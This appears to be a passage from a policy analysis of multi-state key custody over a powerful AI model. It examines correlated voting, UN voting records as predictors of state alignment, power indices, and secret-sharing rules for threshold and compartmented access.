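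The last two rows come from searching all the patterns that fit the stated chances and correlations, which Kaniovski calls the bounds approach. *Exact bounds on the probability of at least k successes* (Kaniovski and Zeigraev, 2010) studies such limits for interchangeable trials, like the nine holders in this example. The problem is harder when the trials need not be interchangeable. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) notes that earlier bounds for pairwise independent events are not the tightest possible in general, and gives an exact upper limit on the chance that at least one such event occurs.

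Nine holders could be dangerous even with no pairwise correlation. For example, one holder could join a release on 45.6% of occasions, two on 48% and six on the remaining 6.4%, with the members chosen at random each time. No real panel would behave so neatly, but such extremes show how little the correlations guarantee. The first three rows of the table already differ by a factor of three for blocking.

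An analyst who wants to narrow the range needs records of how often four, five or six states acted together, as well as the 36 pairwise scores. Such records are harder to collect, and estimating the links within larger groups takes far more data, because nine holders have 84 possible groups of three and 126 of four.

### What jury theory says about correlated votes

Kaniovski's work belongs to a long line of research on juries. Condorcet argued in 1785 that a majority of jurors is more reliable than any one of them. The modern version of his argument assumes that jurors choose between two options by simple majority, vote independently, and are each right with the same probability, above one half. A jury with an odd number of members is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. Three jurors who are each right 75% of the time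 reach the right verdict 84.4% of the time.

Ladha relaxed the assumption of independence in a series of papers in the 1990s. According to Kaniovski's summary of them, the jury theorem still holds if the average correlation between votes stays below a limit, which falls as the jury grows. Ladha also showed that jurors who see the same evidence can cast correlated votes without any contact between them.

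The harm from correlation again depends on information that the pairwise figures leave out. With a correlation of 0.2, Kaniovski finds that the three jurors are right 78.8% of the time under Bahadur's formula. If the votes instead follow the pattern closest to independence, measured by the sum of squared differences, accuracy is 84.4%, the same as for independent votes. Other patterns with the same correlation give anything from 70% to 90%. *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski, 2009) proves that juries of any size have voting patterns in which pairwise correlation doesn't affect a simple majority's accuracy.

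The effect of correlated votes also depends on the voting threshold. *Optimal jury design for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2011) proves that, when jurors are equally competent and their votes are equally correlated, there is a threshold at which correlation does not affect the chance of a correct verdict. More positive correlation makes the jury less accurate below that threshold and more accurate above it.

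A similar crossover appears on the panel under Bahadur's formula. Take a legitimate request that each holder approves 80% of the time.

| Rule | Request passes, independent holders | Request passes, correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6-of-9 | 91.4% | 72.9% |
| 7-of-9 | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 8-of-9 | 43.6% | 61.7% |

Correlation between holders' refusals makes legitimate use harder under the 6-of-9 and 7-of-9 rules but easier under 8-of-9. Under 8-of-9, two refusals are enough to block a request, so independent refusals block requests often. Correlation concentrates refusals on fewer requests, so more of the others are approved.

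Insensitivity to correlation is not enough reason to choose a rule. Kaniovski and Zaigraev point out that a jury may be less accurate at the robust quota than under simple majority rule, and that under unanimity it is always less accurate than a single juror. Of the three rules in the table, 7-of-9 is the least sensitive to correlation, but it stops more legitimate requests than 6-of-9 in both columns.

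Jury theory also assumes that a correct answer exists and that each member tends to choose it. This would hold for some decisions about keys, such as whether a model has passed an agreed safety test, but not for many others, because governments could agree on every fact and still want different things.

### How much power a single share gives

States will also want to know how often their own decision would change the outcome. The standard measure, the Banzhaf index, counts the combinations of other members' votes in which a given member's vote would decide the outcome. It treats every combination as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a fair coin.

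Under the 6-of-9 rule, a holder is decisive when exactly five of the other eight approve. That happens in 56 of the 256 possible combinations of their votes, so each independent holder has a score of 21.9%. A bloc that always votes together can be counted as one member with several shares.

| Member | Allies together | United States apart |
|---|---|---|
| UK, France and Japan (with the US in the first column) | 75% | 59% |
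| China and Russia | 25% | 34% |
| United States alone | – | 16% |
| India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia | 12.5% | 16% |

India has one share in nine in every case, but when the allies act as a bloc, its influence is little more than half what it is on the nominal panel. A member can even have a share and no influence. Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, works through a vote with weights of four, two, two and one and a quota of six. The 6-of-9 rule would become exactly this vote if Brazil and India also formed a bloc. Saudi Arabia, with one share, would then never be decisive, because it could only complete a quota of six if the other shares in favor added up to five, and no combination of four, two and two does.

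In that paper, Kaniovski mainly examines how far off the index is when its assumptions fail. He considers one member who votes independently and others whose votes all have the same correlation c with each other. Every member votes yes half the time. Under simple majority rule with an odd number n of members, the index overstates the independent member's chance of being decisive by a fraction c(n − 1)/2 of the index's value. For nine members and a correlation of 0.1, the index gives 27.3% but the actual chance is 16.4%, which is 40% lower. Positive correlation produces more lopsided votes, in which nobody is decisive. Negative correlation has the opposite effect.

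This bias is exact only for the pattern that Kaniovski assumes, again the one closest to independence, but its direction seems to be more general. Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur’s parametrisation*, simulated every possible voting game with up to six players. Both the Banzhaf index and its main rival, the Shapley–Shubik index, tended to overstate power when votes were positively correlated. The Shapley–Shubik index was usually more accurate, including for the EU Council. It can be derived by giving all members the same chance of voting yes and letting that chance vary from one proposal to the next, so it already allows for some correlation between votes.

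Votes can be correlated even when the voters' positions are unrelated, because they all face the same proposal. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) models voters who each have a randomly placed ideal point and support a proposal if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. Most of them support a proposal that lies nearer the middle than the status quo and oppose one that lies further out. If positions, proposals and the status quo are all spread evenly along a line segment, the correlation is 1/6. Nine such voters would have an effective number of only 3.9, about the same as the example panel, even though none of them follows another. Some of the correlation in UN votes may likewise come from the content of the draft resolutions rather than from diplomacy between states.

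Klößner and Schmidtchen also distinguish being decisive from being successful (on the winning side). As correlation rises, members typically succeed more often and are decisive less often. Even a member with no power succeeds more than half the time, and most often when the others use simple majority rule. A small state might reasonably accept a share that rarely lets it decide the outcome if the panel usually acts as that state wants, but it would have little protection when its interests diverged from those of all the other members.

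### A test against real elections

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss assumption against election results. If votes were independent coin tosses, the winning margin as a share of the vote would shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows. Large electorates would therefore almost always produce very close results.

They fitted a curve of the form cnᵅ to the margins. The exponent α would be −0.5 if people voted independently and zero if size made no difference. For US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was −0.16. The values for elections to Congress, US state legislatures and European national parliaments were also closer to zero than to −0.5.

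The paper's comparison of California and Vermont shows that votes are far from independent. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its results would vary about a sixth as much as Vermont's. With an exponent of −0.16, the margin shrinks only to 56% of Vermont's, roughly what three independent Vermonts would produce.

Gelman and colleagues attribute the difference to local, regional and national swings, such as those caused by a recession or a scandal. To check, they removed the national swing from each presidential election and shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random among the states. This brought the exponent to −0.494, almost exactly the value for independent votes, even though the districts and their spread of opinion were unchanged.

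Defenders of the index reply that it is meant for writing constitutions, when nobody knows which issues or alliances will arise. Kaniovski accepts this use, although he considers the index a poor guide to how often a member will be decisive. Gelman and colleagues don't object to general rules, but argue that such rules should fit patterns found in every system they examined, such as correlated voting.

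That argument applies fairly well to key custody. A treaty's drafters may not know whether the United States will side with its allies in ten years, so it would be unwise to build today's blocs into the rule. But they can be fairly sure that some states will move together, so they can rule out only the case in which all nine decide independently. The electoral evidence does not show how strongly nine governments' decisions would be correlated, because millions of voters respond to the same news, while a government can instruct its representative to resist its influence.

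### Changing the quorum to five or seven

Raising or lowering the threshold is the simplest response to these risks that doesn't require shares from particular groups. Raising it from 5-of-9 to 7-of-9 reduces the number of holders needed to block from five to three and increases the number needed to collude from five to seven. The chances below again assume that each holder has a 20% chance of the act in question.

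| Panel | 5-of-9: block | 5-of-9: release | 6-of-9: block | 6-of-9: release | 7-of-9: block | 7-of-9: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 0.3% | 26.2% | 0.03% |
| Allies together | 11.9% | 11.9% | 21.7% | 5.7% | 28.3% | 2.1% |
| United States apart | 7.3% | 7.3% | 16.4% | 2.8% | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| 2% shock to all nine | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 2.0% |

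If the states were independent, there would be little reason to require more than six signatures. A seventh would triple the risk of a block to reduce a release risk that is already very small. The case for seven is stronger if the allies act as a bloc, because the seventh signature then cuts the risk of a release from 5.7% to 2.1% and adds less than seven percentage points to the risk of a block.

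Changing the threshold also changes the decision counts. If the allies act together, lowering the threshold to five means they can no longer block alone, but they can release the model with any one other state, and the risk of a release doubles. If the United States acts separately, raising the threshold to seven lets Britain, France and Japan block by themselves, and the risk of a block nearly doubles to 31.2%. This is higher than when the allies act together because, when three shares are enough to block, an extra separate decision-maker adds another way to reach three.

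The best rule depends on how much harm each failure would do. A high threshold is easier to justify if a release would be irreversible and a blocked request could be submitted again next month. If the panel controls a model that hospitals or power grids use every day, frequent blocking could be the worse failure.

Raising the threshold barely reduces the risk from a shock that reaches every holder. Requiring seven signatures instead of six lowers the release risk only from 2.2% to 2.0%. Requiring all nine would leave it at 2.0%, and at least one holder would withhold its share from 84% of requests.

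## Whether General Assembly votes predict decisions over keys

The panel's correlations rely heavily on General Assembly votes, but voting on a resolution is very different from deciding what to do with a key. Most resolutions are not binding. The Assembly has now called 34 times for an end to the American embargo on Cuba, which only the US Congress can lift, as Slodkowski (2026) notes in *US gets more countries to oppose UN resolution condemning its Cuba embargo*. By contrast, the model would stop if enough holders withheld their key shares.

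Governments also vote often and quickly. Heraty and Kilby's *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* describes a session on Christmas Eve 2024 in which the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours. The United States voted yes on two paragraphs of a resolution about nuclear war and later told the UN Secretariat that it had meant to vote no. Requests to use a powerful model would be rarer, and governments would presumably consider them for longer.

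A single General Assembly vote seldom changes the result, so a government can use it to please an ally or voters at home. The latest Cuba resolution, for example, passed by a margin of 113. A key holder under the 6-of-9 rule would be decisive 22% of the time by the coin-toss measure, so a careless decision could do harm. Assembly votes are also public, whereas holders might hide their part in an improper release from the allies and voters who influence their public votes.

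The usual reply is that votes still reflect a state's broad interests, which also shape its decisions when more is at stake. If so, its votes should predict those decisions.

### From votes to costlier acts

The war in Ukraine allows a test. Wessel and Deen (2026), in *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster*, list every state's vote on 11 resolutions supporting Ukraine. They also record which states signed the joint statement from the 2024 peace summit at Bürgenstock in Switzerland, which Russia boycotted and campaigned against. Six of the votes took place before the summit, between March 2022 and February 2023. Sorting the 193 UN members by those six votes gives:

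| Earlier votes | States | Signed the summit statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on all six | 76 | 68 (89%) |
| Yes on one to five | 74 | 21 (28%) |
| Yes on none | 43 | 0 |

The votes predicted the signatures well, but this is an easy test because signing, like voting, is a public statement on the same subject. Sanctions are harder to predict. Rios and colleagues count 43 countries that sanctioned Russia. At least one of them, Singapore, is not among the 76 consistent supporters, so at most 42 of the 76 (55%) imposed sanctions.

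In March 2022, six states in the panel voted to demand Russia's withdrawal from Ukraine: the United States, Britain, France, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Only the first four signed the statement or imposed sanctions, and Japan sent no lethal weapons. Treating all six as a coalition would have overestimated its size by half.

The April 2022 vote to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council was a better guide, since only those same four panel members supported it. Votes with practical consequences may therefore be more informative than statements of principle about decisions that require sacrifice. However, the four had already begun their sanctions, so the vote did not predict them.

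Studies of other costly behaviour give similarly limited support. Pomeroy and colleagues found that blocs based on votes had some power to predict armed disputes, but accuracy was low even after they added speeches.

### Measuring relations through events

Votes show what positions two governments take on the Assembly's agenda. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2026) instead measures how governments treat each other. A language model with web search compiled 373,020 events, such as agreements, sanctions and military actions, that involved 24 major nations and the UN's 193 members between 1960 and 2024. It scored each event from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for extreme cooperation. Two countries' score for a year is a weighted average of their current and past events. An event's weight shrinks by 30% a year, to 17% of the original after five years.

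Two trained coders checked the method on 200 pairs of states, each in a particular year, without seeing the model's output. Their yearly scores correlated with the model's at 0.80, compared with 0.76 between the two coders. Three of the model's 856 events in the sample were fabricated.

Fan then tested whether relations with the major nations predict economic growth, comparing each country with itself over time and controlling for its past income, its past relations and shocks common to its region. Income per person was about 10% higher 25 years after a sustained improvement in relations of one standard deviation. Measures built from UN voting similarity showed little or no detectable relationship with later growth.

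The two approaches differ mainly because agreeing with a state is not the same as having good relations with it. Two governments can vote alike on disarmament and Palestine without trading much or helping each other, and close partners can disagree on both. Events also include trade deals and sanctions, which affect growth directly, but that alone does not explain the result, since Fan finds the same positive relationship using only diplomatic or security events.

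Even so, growth is an indirect proxy for decisions over keys. Good relations may encourage two states to act together, but the score does not measure how often they do. Like agreement rates, it also needs a baseline, because 83% of the recorded events are cooperative.

The event score is also not fully independent of UN votes. The database has six events for the United States and Russia in 2022, with an average score of −4.2. Two of them are American campaigns at the UN, one for the resolution condemning the invasion of Ukraine and one for Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council. Without those two, the average is −3.5.

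All nine panel members are among the 24 major nations, so the database covers all 36 pairs, including those that had only an assumed correlation in the earlier table. The database can't supply the missing correlations directly, but an analyst could use it to find pairs whose relations are much closer or more hostile than expected from their votes, and give those pairs a wider range.

### Strategic votes and votes for aid

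A government may also vote against its own preference because another state rewards or threatens it. Heraty and Kilby review several studies that found evidence that the United States bought Assembly votes with aid. Dreher and Sturm studied vote buying through the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

Since 1983, American law has required the State Department to identify the year's most important General Assembly votes and the US aid agency to consider countries' records on them. On average, countries side with the United States more often on these votes than on others. Dreher and Jensen found that countries often move closer to the American position after a change of leader, mostly on the important votes. If new leaders simply held different beliefs, the change would probably appear on other votes too.

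This evidence is consistent with Häge and Hug, who found little sign that a country's general voting record affects how much aid it receives, because payments could influence a few important votes without changing the average much. Comparing a state's important votes with its other votes is therefore useful. If it agrees with the United States much more on the important ones, some of that agreement probably comes from pressure.

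The incentives work best on small countries that depend on aid, and none of the nine panel members is one. They would matter more on a panel that gave key shares to poorer states. A bought vote from such a state would be weak evidence of shared aims, but good reason to worry that its use of the key could be bought too. The state might demand far more for a decisive share than for a vote that doesn't affect the outcome, but a buyer would also have reason to pay more.

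Some governments avoid choosing a side by missing the vote. Heraty and Kilby cite Morse and Coggins, who looked for states that missed one vote but took part in others on the same day. Such absences were more common when the United States opposed Russia or China. Missing the vote lets each side suppose that the absent government would have voted with it. A government holding a key could not stay ambiguous in this way, because a missing share counts as a refusal.

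### What Security Council speeches suggest

The Security Council deals with questions closer to key custody, but it has few contested votes. Bailey, Lee and Voeten, in *Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*, therefore use what governments say there. Their model combines two ways of analysing text. One, called Fighting Words, finds the words that most distinguish one speaker from another. The other, WordFish, places speakers on a line according to how often they use each word:

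expected count = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ)

Here α reflects how much state i speaks, ψ how common word j is, and θ the state's position. As in the voting model, β measures how strongly position matters, in this case for the use of word j. If a word has β = 1, a state at +1 will use it about 7.4 times as often as a state at −1 that speaks as much.

China appears isolated in the Council speeches, with fewer than a handful of non-permanent members close to it. It appears less isolated in Assembly votes, where developing economies tend to vote more with China than with the West. The difference in subjects probably explains much of this, since a government can join China in a large majority on development or Palestine without adopting China's language on security.

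This supports treating India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as separate from China, as both bloc scenarios do. But speeches are as public as votes and have as few consequences for the state making them. The record is also uneven across the panel, because five members have permanent seats on the Security Council, while Saudi Arabia won a seat in 2013 and declined it.

### How far support for Ukraine fell

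Votes can also predict later decisions only if states' positions last. Wessel and Deen report that 141 states supported the first resolution after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and 79 supported the one of 18 December 2025. Because the two resolutions contain different demands, grouping the resolutions in Wessel and Deen's appendix by subject and counting the votes gives a clearer comparison.

| Subject | Votes in favour |
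|---|---|
| Russia's withdrawal from Ukraine | 141 and 140 (March 2022), 143 (October 2022), 141 (February 2023), 93 (February 2025) |
| Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council | 93 (April 2022) |
| Reparations | 94 (November 2022) |
| Safety of nuclear plants | 99 (July 2024) |
| Return of Ukrainian children | 91 (December 2025) |
| Human rights in occupied territories | 81 (December 2024), 79 (December 2025) |

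The two human rights resolutions are the closest match. The later one copies many paragraphs from the earlier one, though it also calls on all parties to respect human rights law. Support fell by two votes, as four states stopped voting yes and two started. No panel member changed its vote.

Support for the withdrawal texts fell by 48 votes between February 2023 and February 2025. The change of subject between March and April 2022 had already caused a similar drop within weeks. The United States and 13 states that Wessel and Deen call "US followers" account for 14 of the 48 lost votes, and all 14 voted yes again on the human rights text in December 2025. The other 34, including Brazil and Saudi Arabia, look more like a lasting loss of support, at least for withdrawal texts.

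These 11 votes also show how little we can learn about correlations from a single subject. If every answer other than yes counts as a refusal, six of the nine panel members never changed their answer, so only three of the 36 pairs have a defined correlation. It is 0.24 for the United States with either Brazil or Saudi Arabia, and 1 for Brazil with Saudi Arabia because they cast identical votes on all 11 resolutions.

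The panel's central estimate for Brazil and Saudi Arabia was 0.1, but their perfect match in votes is a reason to take its high estimate of 0.3 seriously. The match is not evidence that either follows the other, since Bahrain, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen cast the same 11 votes. Wessel and Deen describe both Brazil and Saudi Arabia as preferring a world with several centres of power, so the two probably have similar reasons to keep their distance from both sides. A request that raised the same concern for both could still lead them to withhold their shares.

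### The Cuba vote and American pressure

The annual Cuba resolution was once one of the Assembly's most predictable votes, and 187 states supported it in 2024. Support fell to 165 states in 2025 and 130 in October 2026, according to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026).

| Position | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 165 | 130 | −35 |
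| No | 7 | 17 | +10 |
| Abstention | 12 | 25 | +13 |
| No recorded vote | 9 | 21 | +12 |

The last row gives the rest of the 193 members, which had no recorded vote. The increase in their number accounts for about a third of the lost support. Some may have missed the vote by accident, but the increase is what one would expect if governments wanted to avoid offending either side.

News reports do not name any panel member among the states that moved. Delgado (2026), in *Countries Shift Stance, Leaving Cuban Regime with 35 Fewer UN Backers*, lists 19 states as voting no, two more than the official count, and the United States is the only panel member among them. Delgado also names 12 abstainers, including Germany, and Amiri (2026), in *UN condemns US economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out*, adds Italy and Latvia. Another 11 states that abstained and 21 that did not vote remain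 unnamed, so the full roll call is needed to establish whether Britain, France, Japan or another panel member changed position.

Cuba blamed the losses on coercion. Its foreign minister accused the United States of threatening sanctions, tariffs and visa refusals, and of interfering in elections, according to Xinhua's *Cuban FM slams U.S. strong-arm diplomacy ahead of key UN vote* (2026). The publicly confirmed pressure is milder. Xinhua's *Cuba slams U.S. for pressing countries to vote against lifting embargo* (2026) cites a State Department account of a call in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged El Salvador's president to join the United States in advancing shared priorities at the UN. After the vote, the American ambassador welcomed the shifts by South Korea and Germany as a success for diplomacy, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN votes to condemn embargo of Cuba despite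 US lobbying push* (2026).

Causes other than pressure are also possible. Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister had said in February that her country would not support a dictatorship in Cuba. The text had also changed. Cuba's foreign minister called it the first to address the fuel blockade that Washington imposed in January 2026. But the new wording cannot explain everything. Delgado reports that a procedural vote on debating the embargo received only 136 yes votes in July, and that Germany and Trinidad and Tobago already departed from their usual positions in that vote.

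Treating the two resolutions as the same in an ideal-point model could make a temporary response to tariffs look like a new foreign policy. It is safer to estimate positions both with and without the Cuba vote until later votes show whether the 35 losses last.

The Cuba vote also shows that a long, stable record can give false confidence. Only six states started or stopped voting yes on the Ukraine human rights text from one year to the next. At least 35 did so on the Cuba text, in a year when a powerful state worked hard to change the result. A state seeking control of an AI model would probably make a similar effort to influence key-holders.

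### The few votes on AI

Recorded votes on AI are closer in subject to key custody, but there are very few. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian uses of AI without a vote, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. The recorded votes described earlier were on military AI and autonomous weapons in 2024, and on the scientific panel on AI in February 2026.

| Vote | What it shows about the panel |
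|---|---|
| Military AI (2024) | China voted yes and Russia no |
| Autonomous weapons (2024) | China abstained and Russia voted no |
| Scientific panel on AI (2026) | The United States voted no; every other panel member voted yes or had no recorded vote |

China and Russia therefore agreed on at most one of the three, although they aligned on 67% of all Assembly votes in 2024. The difference could easily be chance, since two states that agree on two thirds of votes will agree on at most one of three 26% of the time. Agreement on only three of ten AI votes would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen by chance only 2% of the time. At the 2024 rate of two recorded votes a year, collecting ten would take five years.

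The vote on the scientific panel also separated the United States from every ally that voted. This fits the scenario in which the United States decides apart from its allies, but the resolution created an advisory body and gave nobody access to a model. A government might oppose a new UN institution and still want strict shared control over dangerous weights, or support the institution without wanting that control. None of these votes was about blocking a partner from using a system it already relied on.

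### Whether a crisis unites a bloc or breaks it

Decisions over keys may matter most in a crisis, when correlations from ordinary times are least reliable. An attack on one ally could lead the others to withhold their shares together, while a dispute between allies could split them. Suppose each holder on the panel has a 20% chance of withholding its share, and China and Russia always act together. The chance of a block is 21.7% if the four allies also act together and 11.1% if they decide independently. If each holder instead has a 20% chance of joining an improper release, the chance of such a release is 5.7% when the allies act together and 0.7% when they decide independently.

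A long record of votes cannot show whether a crisis would make allies act more alike or less. Suppose 5% of requests come during a crisis, the refusal rate is the same throughout, and two allies' decisions have a correlation of 0.5 outside crises. If the correlation rises to 0.9 in a crisis, the correlation over all requests is 0.52, and if it falls to zero, the overall figure is 0.475. That difference of 0.045 is much smaller than the margin of error from a year's votes, which is about 0.15.

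Joint action in a crisis can also make a bloc look more united than it is, because each state may have its own reason to refuse. If each of four allies has a 20% chance of refusing and they decide independently, all four refuse 0.16% of the time. If a crisis worries each of them enough to raise that chance to 60%, all four refuse 13% of the time, 81 times as often, even though they still decide independently.

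One way to separate these explanations is to see how other states vote when a leading state reverses its position. The United States did so in February 2025, when it voted no on a Ukraine resolution. Of the 13 other states that Wessel and Deen class as followers, four also voted no, seven abstained and two did not vote. All 13 returned to voting yes with the United States on the human rights resolution in December. These shared shifts are good evidence of a link, although Wessel and Deen caution that some states may simply have wanted to avoid choosing between the United States and Ukraine.

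Britain, France and Japan kept voting yes throughout, so the bloc split, and the three evidently do not follow the United States automatically. But the dispute was about a third country and began with the United States, so these votes are weaker evidence of what they would do if another state attacked Japan or used the model against one of them. External danger does not reliably unite allies, however, since Nieman and Gibler found more broken commitments in more dangerous regions.

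A bloc can also split when an outside power puts pressure on its members. In 2024 at most six UN members failed to support the Cuba resolution, so the EU must have been almost united. Two years later, Lithuania and Slovenia voted no while Germany and Italy abstained. Similar pressure on key-holders could make a few European states withhold their shares even if the rest of the EU did not.

The order of decisions, like the dates of sanctions, can help show which states follow others, but not when allies act on the same day. Cases in which allies' interests conflict are therefore more informative. An ally's decision to withhold its share is much stronger evidence of a bloc if it urgently needs the model than if it has nothing to lose.

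## Choosing holders and share rules to offset alignment

A panel's designers can offset alignment by choosing which states hold shares and how the shares combine. Suppose they add a tenth holder to the example panel, in the scenario where the four allies act together and the effective number is about 3.5. Adding another ally makes the bloc sizes 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which lowers the effective number to 100/32, or about 3.1. Adding a state that belongs to neither bloc raises it to 100/24, or about 4.2.

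Adding a holder can reduce independence because its correlations with the other holders count as well as its share. A tenth holder that joins the bloc of four raises the sum of the correlation table from 23 to 32, or 39%, but raises the square of the number of holders only from 81 to 100, or 23%. The effective number is the square divided by the sum, so it falls. If the tenth holder joined China and Russia instead, the effective number would be almost unchanged, at 3.6. With the central correlations instead of perfect blocs, a tenth holder lowers the effective number if its average correlation with the other nine is above about 0.23.

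The threshold matters as well. The chances below again assume that each holder has a 20% chance of the act in question.

| Tenth holder | 6-of-10: block | 6-of-10: release | 7-of-10: block | 7-of-10: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ally | 20.1% | 11.8% | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Unaligned state | 13.9% | 6.9% | 23.0% | 2.8% |

Giving an extra share to a fifth ally and raising the threshold from six to seven leaves both risks exactly as they were with nine holders. If the threshold stays at six, the risk of a release doubles.

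### Capping a bloc's shares

The simplest remedy is to limit how many shares any bloc may hold. In a 6-of-9 scheme the limit is three, one short of the four needed to block a release. In an m-of-n scheme where no bloc holds more than c shares, blocking a release takes at least (n − m + 1)/c separate decisions and approving one takes at least m/c, each rounded up.

The four allies exceed the limit by one. Replacing Japan with an unaligned state would leave one bloc of three, one bloc of two and four separate states. These are the same sizes as when the United States acts apart, so the risks would also be the same, at 16.4% for a block and 2.8% for a release. Japan would have reason to object, since it would lose its share because of how its allies behave.

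### Giving a bloc one joint share

A bloc could instead hold a single share, which its members control together. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes how to do this with two rounds of Shamir's scheme. The dealer first splits the key into one share per group, then splits each group's share among its members. If the allies' inner rule is 3-of-4, any three of them can recover the joint share, so no single ally can block its recovery.

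The example panel would then have five shares: one for the allies, one for China and Russia, and one each for India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. A 4-of-5 rule cuts the risk of a release to 0.7% but raises the risk of a block to 26.3%. Under a 3-of-5 rule both risks are 5.8%, so blocks are much rarer than under the original rule and releases are about as likely. However, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia could then release the model by themselves, whereas the original rule required six governments.

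Great powers would probably refuse to hold a joint share. Aarne and Petrie suggest a collective approver for smaller states, which would otherwise have no say, and they expect major states to bargain for their own vetoes. A joint share is therefore more plausible for bringing in small allies than for merging the votes of the United States, Britain, France and Japan.

### Requiring shares from named groups

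The third remedy leaves every state its share but requires signatures from particular groups. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) calls such schemes compartmented. Its example is a treaty under which an action needs the agreement of two members of an American control team and two members of a Soviet one, so the action can't go ahead if every American controller agrees but only one Soviet controller does. The better of the paper's two geometric constructions lets each team recover a single point, which serves as its input to the overall scheme, and halves the information each controller holds.

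Later versions add an overall threshold. *Hash function based secret sharing scheme designs* (2011) gives an example that requires four participants in total, with at least one from each group. A panel rule could likewise require six shares, including at least one from China or Russia.

Giving some states extra shares cannot produce this rule. Suppose China and Russia hold w shares each, the other seven hold one each, and use takes t shares. The seven must fail without China and Russia, so t is more than 7. Five of them with China must succeed, so 5 + w is at least t, and w is more than 2. Three of them with both China and Russia make only five states and must fail, so 3 + 2w is less than t. But t is at most 5 + w, so w is less than 2, a contradiction. (Unequal holdings do not help, because averaging them within each group gives the same case.)

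Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, proved the same limitation for a smaller case, in which either A and B or C and D may recover a secret. They also showed how to share a secret under any rule in which adding members to a qualified group leaves it qualified. The full list of qualified groups is called the access structure. Their method writes the rule as a formula and splits the secret at each step:

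- For "X and Y", pick two random numbers that add up to the secret, and give one to each side.
- For "X or Y", give the same number to both sides.
- For "any k of these", use an ordinary threshold scheme.

The panel's rule is "any six of the nine, and China or Russia". Suppose the key is 42 and all sums are taken modulo 101, so 101 is subtracted from any total that reaches it. The dealer picks 77 at random, then calculates the number that must be added to it to give the key. That number is 66, because 77 + 66 = 143 and 143 − 101 = 42. The dealer shares 77 among all nine states with a 6-of-9 scheme and gives 66 to both China and Russia. Six states including China can recover 77, add China's 66 and obtain the key. The seven states other than China and Russia can recover 77 but learn nothing about the key, because every value from 0 to 100 remains equally likely.

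The earlier method in *Multiple assignment scheme*, by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, also handles any access structure, but its basic form shares the secret separately with each qualified group. The panel's rule has 77 minimal qualified groups, so China would hold 56 pieces and India 50. With the formula, China holds two pieces and India one.

Computing overhead is not a serious obstacle. Alpos and Cachin (2022) implemented distributed signatures and two other cryptographic tools with rules written as formulas, and found little or no extra overhead compared with thresholds. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a post from the University of Bern group cryptobern, reports a related test of a 16-member rule that requires approval from three of four areas and has 792 smallest quorums. The system ran somewhat more slowly than with a plain threshold. New compartmented schemes are riskier than old ones because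 cryptographers are still probing them for flaws, as *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026) does with one recent design.

### What a required signature costs

Under the ordinary 6-of-9 rule, China and Russia need two more holders to block a use of the model. If every use also requires a share from at least one of them, the two can block it without any other holder.

The requirement stops eight coalitions from releasing the model: the group of all seven states other than China and Russia, and the seven groups of six drawn from those states. It also creates eight new blocking coalitions, which are China and Russia alone and the pair with any one other state. The numbers match because whenever a rule stops a group from releasing the model, the states outside that group together gain the power to block release.

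When the allies act together, the requirement looks like a poor trade, because it lowers the risk of a release only from 5.7% to 4.0% and raises the risk of a block from 21.7% to 36.0%. If China and Russia would never join the allies in a release, the requirement lowers the release risk from 2.1% under the ordinary rule to zero. China and Russia might well refuse to join the panel without that protection.

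Requiring a share from at least one of India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia instead lowers the risk of a release to 3.6% and raises the risk of a block much less, to 22.2%, because three separate governments rarely refuse at once. The risk of a block would be higher if the three acted together, and Brazil's and Saudi Arabia's identical votes on Ukraine are a reason to check whether they would.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) found a similar trade-off in tests of a different kind of shared control, in which several parties had to approve edits to a shared model. A two-of-three majority passed an edit that harmed the third party. When approval had to be unanimous and the data were unreliable, a mistaken party vetoed the correct edit in 32 of 200 random cases.

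A required share can also be lost. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed key shares from all three trustees to count its 2025 election, and one trustee lost his. The association reran the election and changed its rule to require any two of the three shares. A panel should therefore never require any particular state's share. If it requires a share from a group, that group needs at least two members, any one of which can provide it.

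### How states might resist or manipulate the grouping

Governments may reject a label that implies they follow another country. India is unlikely to accept a treaty that lists it in China's bloc, even if the two often vote the same way at the UN.

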